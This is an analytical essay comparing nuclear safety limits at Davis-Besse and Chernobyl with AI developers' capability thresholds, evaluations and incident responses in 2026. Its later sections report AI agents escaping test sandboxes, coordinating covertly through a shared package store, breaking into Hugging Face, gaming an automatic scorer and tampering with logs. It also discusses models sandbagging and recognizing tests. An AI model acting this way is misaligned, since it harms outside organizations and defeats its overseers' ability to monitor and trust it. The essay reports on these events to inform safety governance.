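In spring 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. Such cracks are more dangerous than cracks along a nozzle, because the nozzle could break off. The NRC asked the most susceptible plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait for its refuelling outage in spring 2002. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant down, but after receiving more information from the operator, it accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002, with extra precautions in the meantime.

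At 4 inches a year, the acid could have removed another half inch of steel during the 47-day delay. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report from the audit office of Congress, found that the NRC's estimate of the risk of waiting was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate was higher than the agency generally accepts.

The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the agency, the company and the industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks, some at the same plant. In 1992 Davis-Besse ran for about a year with a leaking vent-pipe connection on a steam generator because its staff expected negligible corrosion, and the acid removed more than an inch of metal. In 1999 the NRC penalized the plant's owner for corrosion of a valve (Lochbaum 2016, *Davis-Besse Leaked Reactor Cooling Water, Again*). The task force also found that the company had accepted degraded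 equipment for years, and that the NRC had not put together the information it already had. An NRC inspector at the plant learned of boric acid on the reactor vessel head in the spring of 2000 but did not investigate or tell his supervisor.

Senior managers accepted all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. One recommendation was to decide whether plants should install equipment that detects leaks well below 1 gallon a minute. In 2006 Davis-Besse's operator accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about past inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million.

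A stricter leak limit would probably not have prevented the damage. The company might have reacted sooner to a limit of 0.1 gallons a minute, but the crack could have leaked less than that and still destroyed the head. In February 2003, the NRC ordered companies to inspect the bare metal of their vessel heads and to look for cracks inside the nozzles at regular intervals. These inspections were a better remedy because they tested the barrier directly.

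### The reactivity margin at Chernobyl

The operators at Davis-Besse could at least read the quantity that their limit restricted, whereas those at Chernobyl could not read theirs in time and did not know the main reason it mattered.

The Chernobyl reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design that uses graphite to slow neutrons and boiling water to remove heat. The water's main effect on neutrons is to absorb them, so if more of it turns to steam, fewer neutrons are lost and the power can rise, which makes more steam. In most power reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so extra steam reduces the power. How strongly extra steam raised the power in an RBMK depended partly on how many control rods were in the core, because the rods also absorb neutrons.

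The plant therefore needed a minimum for the rods, and its rules set one. The operating reactivity margin measured how much the rods in the core were holding back the chain reaction, expressed as an equivalent number of standard rods. In steady operation, the margin was normally 28 to 32, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Below 26, the operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down.

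These limits were introduced after an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought they were meant to keep enough rods available to spread power evenly through a very large core. That was a good reason for the limits, but there were two others. With too few rods in the core, steam had a much stronger effect on the power, and rods pulled all the way out took longer to reduce the reaction in an emergency.

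The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to work through some 4,000 measurements. The margin was also not connected to the automatic protection system, so the reactor could keep running with a margin below 15 until a person noticed and stopped it.

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators were preparing a test of the turbine generator. The power had fallen far below the planned level, and they withdrew many control rods to partly restore it. By 1 a.m. the margin was below the 15-rod minimum. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* reports that later calculations put it at 8 rods at 1:22:30. The test began about half a minute later, and soon afterwards someone pressed the emergency shutdown button.

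The rods had a design fault that made this dangerous. Each had a section of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod began to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. Engineers had discovered the effect at another RBMK plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. The power surged and destroyed the reactor.

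The 1986 Soviet account blamed the accident almost entirely on operators breaking the rules. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) put more of the blame on the design and on the way operators received safety information. Its expert group thought it likely that the operators did not know the value of the margin during the critical part of the test, when the computer had become unreliable, though they probably knew it was falling. The group still considered some of their actions badly misjudged, including on-the-spot changes to the test procedure.

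The group also questioned whether the margin was the right thing to limit. With the same total, the reactor could respond very differently to a shutdown depending on where the rods were, but staff apparently believed that the equivalent of 15 rods in the core was safe wherever they were. Even with a perfect display, the operators would have learned only that they had broken the rule, not whether the rods were in useful positions.

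An article in Nuclear Engineering International complains that the reactor's designers and the IAEA's experts keep putting more weight on the margin. The complaint has some force, because a low margin would have been much less dangerous in a reactor with sound rods and a weaker response to steam. It is less convincing as a defence of ignoring the limit, which required the operators to shut down whether or not they understood it.

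American reactors also have limits on quantities that no instrument displays, such as the boiling limit, but operators can read the temperature, pressure and power that stand in for them. The automatic protection acts on those same readings. The Bases give the reason for each specification, an explanation the Chernobyl operators didn't have. But a written reason isn't enough by itself. Davis-Besse's limit on leakage through cracks in the metal was zero, because any such leak is a sign that the metal is deteriorating, yet its managers tolerated years of evidence that something was leaking.

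After the accident, Soviet engineers put a numerical display of the margin in RBMK control rooms. They also made the emergency shutdown faster and added fixed neutron absorbers to the core, which weakened the effect of steam. The faster shutdown and the absorbers were probably more important, because they work even when nobody is watching the display.

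## What AI capability thresholds measure

AI developers write most of their thresholds in words, unlike the numerical limits at Davis-Besse and Chernobyl. OpenAI, for example, asks whether a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Somebody has to decide how much assistance is meaningful before a test can show that a model has crossed that threshold.

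### The thresholds in force

In shortened form, the thresholds of three leading developers are:

| | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
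| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2: significantly helps stronger teams make new weapons, with potential for damage far beyond past catastrophes | No formal threshold | Doubles the pace of AI progress |
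| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with few or moderate resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with major attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Substantially speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling it, or can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

The OpenAI rows come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025. OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It began rewriting the framework that August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the wording may change. Anthropic's thresholds come from the policy it rewrote in February 2026. Google DeepMind's thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, come from its September 2025 framework.

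Most of these thresholds describe a difference. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools, and the pace of research with its pace in 2024. Checking a pressure limit takes one reading, but checking one of these thresholds takes two measurements, one with AI and one without. The measurement without AI is getting harder to make because fewer people now work without it.

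Capability tests usually measure something easier than the threshold describes. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it gave 20 molecular biologists with PhDs up to 20 hours to write detailed plans for new laboratory procedures. Some had the model and the rest had only the internet, and experts scored the plans. This tests whether a model helps a trained biologist write a plan, but not whether it helps anyone make a weapon.

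In cybersecurity tests, models attack practice targets such as deliberately vulnerable computers or copies of real software with known flaws. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every problem in one widely used set, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cybersecurity tests could no longer measure the model's ability.

Anthropic's automated tests of AI research had also stopped being informative. Its threshold at the time was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, so it asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could probably do that within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do it already. Anthropic followed up with the last five and found that they had been judging a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model had reached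 the threshold. Its account mentions no similar follow-up with the other eleven, so it may have corrected only the mistakes that overstated the model's ability. A nuclear operator is not allowed to reconsider a test result in this way when a generator takes 11 seconds to start instead of 10.

OpenAI's figures on its own research show how hard it is to tell whether an AI research threshold has been met. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The High threshold, which roughly describes an assistant for each researcher, concerns the quality of the work, but this figure measures only the amount.

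The developers themselves decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decisions. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the assessment, and at Google DeepMind, an internal governance body does.

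Outside organizations test some models before release, but they only advise. There is also a dispute about how much staff expertise supports OpenAI's process. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Whether a threshold works like a mode

A plant that warms above 200°F enters Mode 4 and needs a second diesel generator. Nobody considers this a failure, because a reactor has to heat up to start. Capability thresholds arguably work the same way, because crossing one imposes further conditions on the developer but does not forbid it to continue.

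OpenAI's High thresholds fit this description. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, explains that a model that reaches High in biology needs stronger security, plus safeguards against misuse if OpenAI offers it to outsiders. A model that reaches High in cyber needs the same protections, and probably also safeguards against its own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. Similarly, a limiting condition specifies which equipment a nuclear plant must have working in particular operating modes.

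The Critical thresholds fit badly because they are closer to safety limits, which require the operator to stop. Under version 2, OpenAI was to halt further development of a model that reached Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. However, OpenAI could resume without outside approval, while a nuclear company needs the regulator's permission to restart.

Operators also choose when to enter a mode, and specification 3.0.4 generally requires them to check the equipment first. An AI developer finds out what a model can do only after training has produced the ability. Operators can cool a reactor down to return to an earlier mode, but a developer has no equivalent step. Even if it withdraws a model from customers, the weights still exist and somebody could steal them.

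OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages that are much more like a reactor's modes: research in sealed-off computer environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. As with reactor modes, the company enters each stage deliberately and relies on different protections in each. During training, it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave.

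If a model's stages correspond to a reactor's operating modes, its capability is more like the burnup of nuclear fuel. Burnup only increases, and the limit on fuel temperature tightens as it does. Similarly, a more capable model needs stronger safeguards at every stage. The comparison fails on measurement, because engineers can calculate burnup closely from the energy the fuel has produced, but developers have no equivalent way to calculate a model's dangerous capabilities.

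### From harm to decision: cyber and Astra

The best case for following a threshold all the way through is GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated Critical in any category.

OpenAI's framework starts with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition is precise enough that OpenAI could have asked how likely a given model is to cause such harm.

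The next step is to describe how the harm might happen. A model could find unknown flaws in the software running hospitals, banks or power grids, and attackers could use them before the software's owners can fix them. OpenAI then identifies the ability that would make this possible, which is finding such flaws and building working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

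A reactor's technical specifications are based on an accident analysis, and OpenAI's framework has no equivalent. It does not estimate how much more likely a severe attack becomes when a model can break into ten well-defended systems instead of two. It also does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how often the model must succeed.

OpenAI judged whether Astra met its Critical threshold through a series of assessments, not a calculation. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers with extra safeguards. In practice, Critical worked as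 a condition on release, even though OpenAI had written it as a reason to stop.

Several AI safety experts had already reached the same conclusion from different evidence. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The experts told Fortune (2026) that month that the break-in seemed to show OpenAI's models were already at the Critical level. One of the NRC's four criteria uses operating experience in a similar way. But an incident reveals a capability only after it has done some damage, and a threshold is meant to prompt action earlier.

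The missing calculation is a problem for the whole field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which brought together 22 experts, observes that nuclear engineers can usually specify how a system fails, whereas a general-purpose AI system can fail in far more ways than anyone can list. The European Union's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is.

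Nuclear engineers can also miss possible failures, as Fukushima showed, but they can calculate what would happen in the accidents they choose to analyze. For Astra, OpenAI had to judge both which attacks mattered and how much each additional ability would add to the risk.

### How far a time horizon can be trusted

The most widely quoted measure of AI ability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR collects software tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt them and fits a curve to the results:

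chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the model may finish in minutes.

To estimate h, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails, but it has few tasks long enough for the best models to fail. Its first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. In May 2026 it gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it published three values instead of one and cautioned that the figures were not robust.

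This is the same problem as using a boiling correlation outside the range of its experiments, which the NRC does not allow a plant to do. The measurement can still rank older models and show a trend, but it provides little information about the capabilities of the newest models, which are the ones thresholds are meant for.

Longer tasks would let METR measure longer time horizons, but they are expensive to make. For a task that takes an expert a week, someone has to write it, have experts complete it to establish the time, and check that a model can't get the answer by a shortcut. If horizons double every few months, METR will need much longer tasks every year.

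### Models that recognize tests

AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and could behave differently as a result, which a diesel generator cannot do. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed several leading models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92.

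A model that recognizes when it is being tested might behave well only during tests of its behaviour, or deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is worse for capability thresholds, because a developer that sees a low score will conclude that it needs fewer safeguards.

Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, early access to Opus 4.6. The model's output included remarks that it was probably being tested. These remarks were so frequent that Apollo decided it could not learn much about the model's behaviour without building new experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

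Even without sandbagging, a test shows only what a model did with the tools and instructions it had that day, and people may later find better ones. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, points out that a test therefore gives a lower bound on ability, and that developers often treat it as an upper bound. The review was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic by default. It covers versions of the frameworks that the companies have since replaced, but the point about lower bounds applies to any capability test.

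Nuclear engineers handle uncertainty by making pessimistic assumptions, such as adding 20% to the decay heat. AI testers can partly do the same by removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, giving it good tools and allowing it many attempts. But they cannot know how much ability is still hidden after that, so they have no equivalent of the 20% margin.

### The biology trial

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology is to compare novices who are given it with novices who aren't. The research organization Active Site did this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. They worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus.

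About 5% of the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it. On individual tasks, the AI group usually did somewhat better. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

That interval includes both a moderate reduction in the chance of success with AI and more than a doubling of it. A larger trial would narrow the interval. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. That is around four times as many people in total as took part. The factor K in the boiling limit depends on the same trade-off between sample size and precision.

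But testing more people would not settle whether a model reaches the High or CB-1 threshold, because neither threshold gives a number. A developer could call a 1.4-fold improvement "meaningful" or not. The NRC faced the same kind of choice with its 95% criterion and made it in advance for all plants. AI developers could do the same, for example by counting help as significant if it doubles the success rate.

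Trial results also go out of date quickly. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and better ones had replaced them by the time the results appeared in early 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. A generator that passed its test last month is probably still working, but a developer can learn very little about this year's models from a test of last year's.

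### When a developer cannot rule it out

Developers know that these instruments are weak, so when they cannot show that a model is below a threshold, they treat it as if it were above.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI took the same approach when it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology that July and GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity in February 2026. The August statement about Astra followed the same reasoning at a higher level.

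Nuclear practice supports this precautionary approach, because operators must treat a generator that fails its test as inoperable. Precaution also makes exact measurement less important. If a developer adds safeguards whenever there is serious doubt, it doesn't matter much whether the real improvement for novices is 1.4-fold or twofold.

The reply works best when the safeguards are a small burden on the developer. A filter that blocks questions about weapons uses some computing power and annoys some biologists. Halting development could cost a developer billions of dollars, so it would be much more tempted to find that a threshold has definitely not been crossed. The survey about Opus 4.6 concerned a threshold whose crossing would have expensive consequences, and Anthropic looked for reasons to discount the doubters.

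Precaution also works only if someone doubts the result, so it offers no protection if a model hides its ability well enough to produce a convincing low score. Once models reach the top of every test, a developer can never rule out any capability, so the tests no longer distinguish the models that need stronger safeguards from those that don't. The decision then rests on what the company's staff think, as it did with Opus 4.6.

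### Exact lines that miss the danger

One remedy is to replace the sentences with numbers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities about AI that automates AI research. The interviewees were divided on whether governments or companies should set red lines for it, and even supporters saw a difficulty with exact lines. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people have in mind.

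Other interviewees worried about timing. One thought a line set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Another expected any fixed threshold to look silly in hindsight. A former employee of a leading AI company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", a description that also fits a 72-hour limit. The interviewees were not a random sample, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, but the problem they describe is easy to find in practice.

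In late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the industry agree on a series of capability thresholds and that developers show their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they would measure capability partly by perplexity, which OpenAI describes as its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

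Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower values. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing evenly among eight words. Perplexity is exact and takes little compute to calculate. METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the strongest models well, but perplexity is unlikely to have this problem.

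Perplexity also has little direct connection with harm. Nobody can say at what perplexity a model becomes able to attack a power grid. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Having an outside body test models on a shared text could make the values comparable and checkable, but it would not strengthen their link to harm.

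The more promising part of the proposal is its criteria for passing the first threshold, which would focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This would test the protection itself, as the NRC did when it ordered companies to inspect the bare metal of their vessel heads.

*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues, among other criticisms, that OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement would take effect too late. The threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months". If that means six months, AI would make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before the threshold applied. The post puts the total at about three years once the period of acceleration is included. Anthropic's threshold, which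 is a twofold acceleration, would apply sooner.

Another complaint was that nobody can measure the acceleration. OpenAI defines a generation of improvement only by example. The research group Epoch AI has estimated how quickly better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given result, and its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom. This uncertainty is a problem for Anthropic too, because a threshold of twofold acceleration would apply earlier than a fivefold one but would be harder to distinguish from measurement error.

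The critic proposes instead to halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, because a good researcher needs about that long to write a paper for a major AI conference. The critic admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary, but the larger problem is that two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than 20 times the longest time horizon METR can reliably measure.

The wording also needs care, because "two months" could mean working time or calendar time. METR counts working time, which makes two months about 350 hours. At the critic's assumed rate of one doubling every three and a half months, a 16-hour horizon would reach 350 hours in about 16 months. If two months included every calendar hour, it would take about 23 months, which is close to the critic's estimate of roughly two years.

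The critic has a stronger case for outside judges. Outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement, where the company's own researchers are the main users and most of the evidence is internal.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Nuclear limits are usually based on a statement of how much risk is tolerable, such as the NRC's guideline of one in a million for added core damage probability. AI developers' safety frameworks rarely include one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already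 thought of.

The scores measure what companies had written down by late 2025, not their behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, so an unreachable standard does not fully explain the low scores. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) offers the partial excuse that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models.

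Collman and colleagues want developers to publish the probabilities that they think justify continuing, including the chance that they've missed something. Developers could reasonably object that these numbers would be guesses, and the Reactor Safety Study shows how misleading a confident guess can be. But critics could challenge that study because Rasmussen's team had published its figures and methods, and they can't challenge an unstated belief that the risk from Astra is acceptable in the same way.

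In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, object that AI companies now both estimate risks and decide which ones to accept. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to found risk analysis after working on the atomic bomb. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, the level of risk people routinely accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that talk of an arms race with China helps AI companies to justify lower standards.

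Their account of nuclear history is a little generous, since the public never voted on how much risk the 72-hour limit should allow. But the AEC was a public body that published its reasons, and its opponents could challenge the emergency cooling criteria at a hearing. When Anthropic or OpenAI decides what "significant" or "many" means, outsiders can comment only afterwards.

The value of the safeguards that a threshold switches on depends on how often they fail. In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which covers the use of AI inside nuclear plants. The paper concludes that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system. It adds that testing alone could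 not give much assurance, because AI systems have too many internal states to cover.

The regulators were writing about AI as plant equipment, not about chatbots or weapons. The statement is still relevant to AI developers because many of their safeguards are AI components, such as a second model that monitors the first for misbehaviour. A company can count how often a monitor misses a set of known attacks, much as plant operators count failed generator starts. But attackers look for the cases that the monitor misses, so the failure rate in testing may be a poor guide to the rate in use.

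The regulators advised against relying on the AI component at all where failure would be serious. They suggested surrounding it with simpler conventional equipment that limits what it can do, so that the plant stays safe even if the AI fails in an unexpected way. OpenAI's decision to train its most advanced models without live internet access follows the same principle, since a model can't use a connection that doesn't exist, whatever it learns.

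## What AI developers do when a limit is crossed

When one of a nuclear plant's diesel generators fails, the operators look up the required action and its deadline. In 2026 AI models repeatedly did things that nobody had authorized, and their developers had no such instructions, so they had to work out their responses at the time. The developers' frameworks mostly cover what a model is able to do, but most of the trouble came from what models did during tests and training.

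| Case | Happened | Found | Action | Resumption, and who decided | Did the company's framework prescribe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | July | Halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training | After several weeks; Anthropic | No |
| An OpenAI agent is active on an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | None known | – | – |
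| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 19–20 July | Withdrew the test, shut down the main model and locked away its weights | Other work resumed case by case; OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI's Astra may have reached Critical | By 7 August | 7 August, in tests | Paused work below a new security standard, paused some training for two weeks and held back the largest run | Largest run restarted 28 August; OpenAI | Partly |
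| An OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Paused training and internal use of the most capable models | 1 October; OpenAI | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra oversteps its authority in tests | By September | Before release | Shelved the October release | OpenAI still gave it as an example of a held-back model on 18 November | Partly |
| Anthropic delays its next model | No incident | – | Moved the start of training from November to January and paused general releases | Anthropic will decide in January | No |

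A short deadline helps little if nobody discovers the problem for three months, as happened with the Anthropic breaches. Nuclear plants limit that delay by testing regularly, but AI developers found several of these cases only by reviewing old records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent (a model working through a task by itself, with tools) had its own sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for attacks, because it wanted to see the most the models could do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, took part, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage.

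The sandboxes shared a store of software packages that agents could install. The attack began there, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for each other in the store, then used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the store | An alert went off on 27 June; staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
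| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet by another route | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
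| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | OpenAI received an alert, stopped the test and realized that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| 21–29 July | | OpenAI announced its role, shut down the research model and secured its weights |

On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Operators in a nuclear control room would not have had that choice, but OpenAI had no rule for when to treat a sandbox as inoperable.

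On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control. They closed the flaw the agents had used, and testing resumed two days later. But they had not established why the agents were attacking the store, and incident managers did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. A day after the restart, agents were on the internet again. Some of them ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first message board and the earlier route to the internet were available, so rebuilding the store probably did not change the agents' behaviour. A nuclear company that exceeds a safety limit has to establish the cause before it restarts, and a similar requirement might have helped here.

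The test itself was part of the cause. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and the longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the board between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. About 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary, Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. The agents spent the following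 days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs.

The two accounts differ about the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasizes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but the outside investigators think they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could reduce the danger by removing impossible tasks and keeping answers off the internet. If they wanted to fool the scorer, any automatically graded task could cause the same behaviour.

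OpenAI was also lucky in how it found out. Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned agents inside its own network and had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies compared what they had found. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone that weekend, the company might have taken much longer to recognize them as the attackers.

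### The pauses in August

OpenAI first took measures that applied to the test and the research model. It also paused most work in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader pause, in which it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score on a task, so a model that cheats successfully learns to cheat more. The largest planned run stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller runs, evaluations, other research and work on products continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety.

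The pause therefore covered models that had not attacked anyone. This was still reasonable because those models trained on the same kind of infrastructure with the same kind of rewards. OpenAI found in its review that cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the research model.

The other reason for the pause was Astra. When OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, it also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is the closest any company came in 2026 to following its own framework. OpenAI's framework called for a halt at Critical until the company had specified safeguards. OpenAI wrote the new security standard that summer and let work that met it continue. On 28 August, after putting the new requirements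 in place, it restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical. Restarting before the announcement is awkward, although OpenAI could answer that it had already done what a Critical finding requires.

OpenAI acknowledged that the framework was not enough. It said that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it.

Anthropic's pause followed a similar discovery. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that a staff review of 141,000 test runs had found that its models broke into three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The tests went back to April and were misconfigured, so models that should have been attacking practice targets could reach real ones. Anthropic has no formal threshold for cyber ability, so these breaches did not cross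 any line in its policy.

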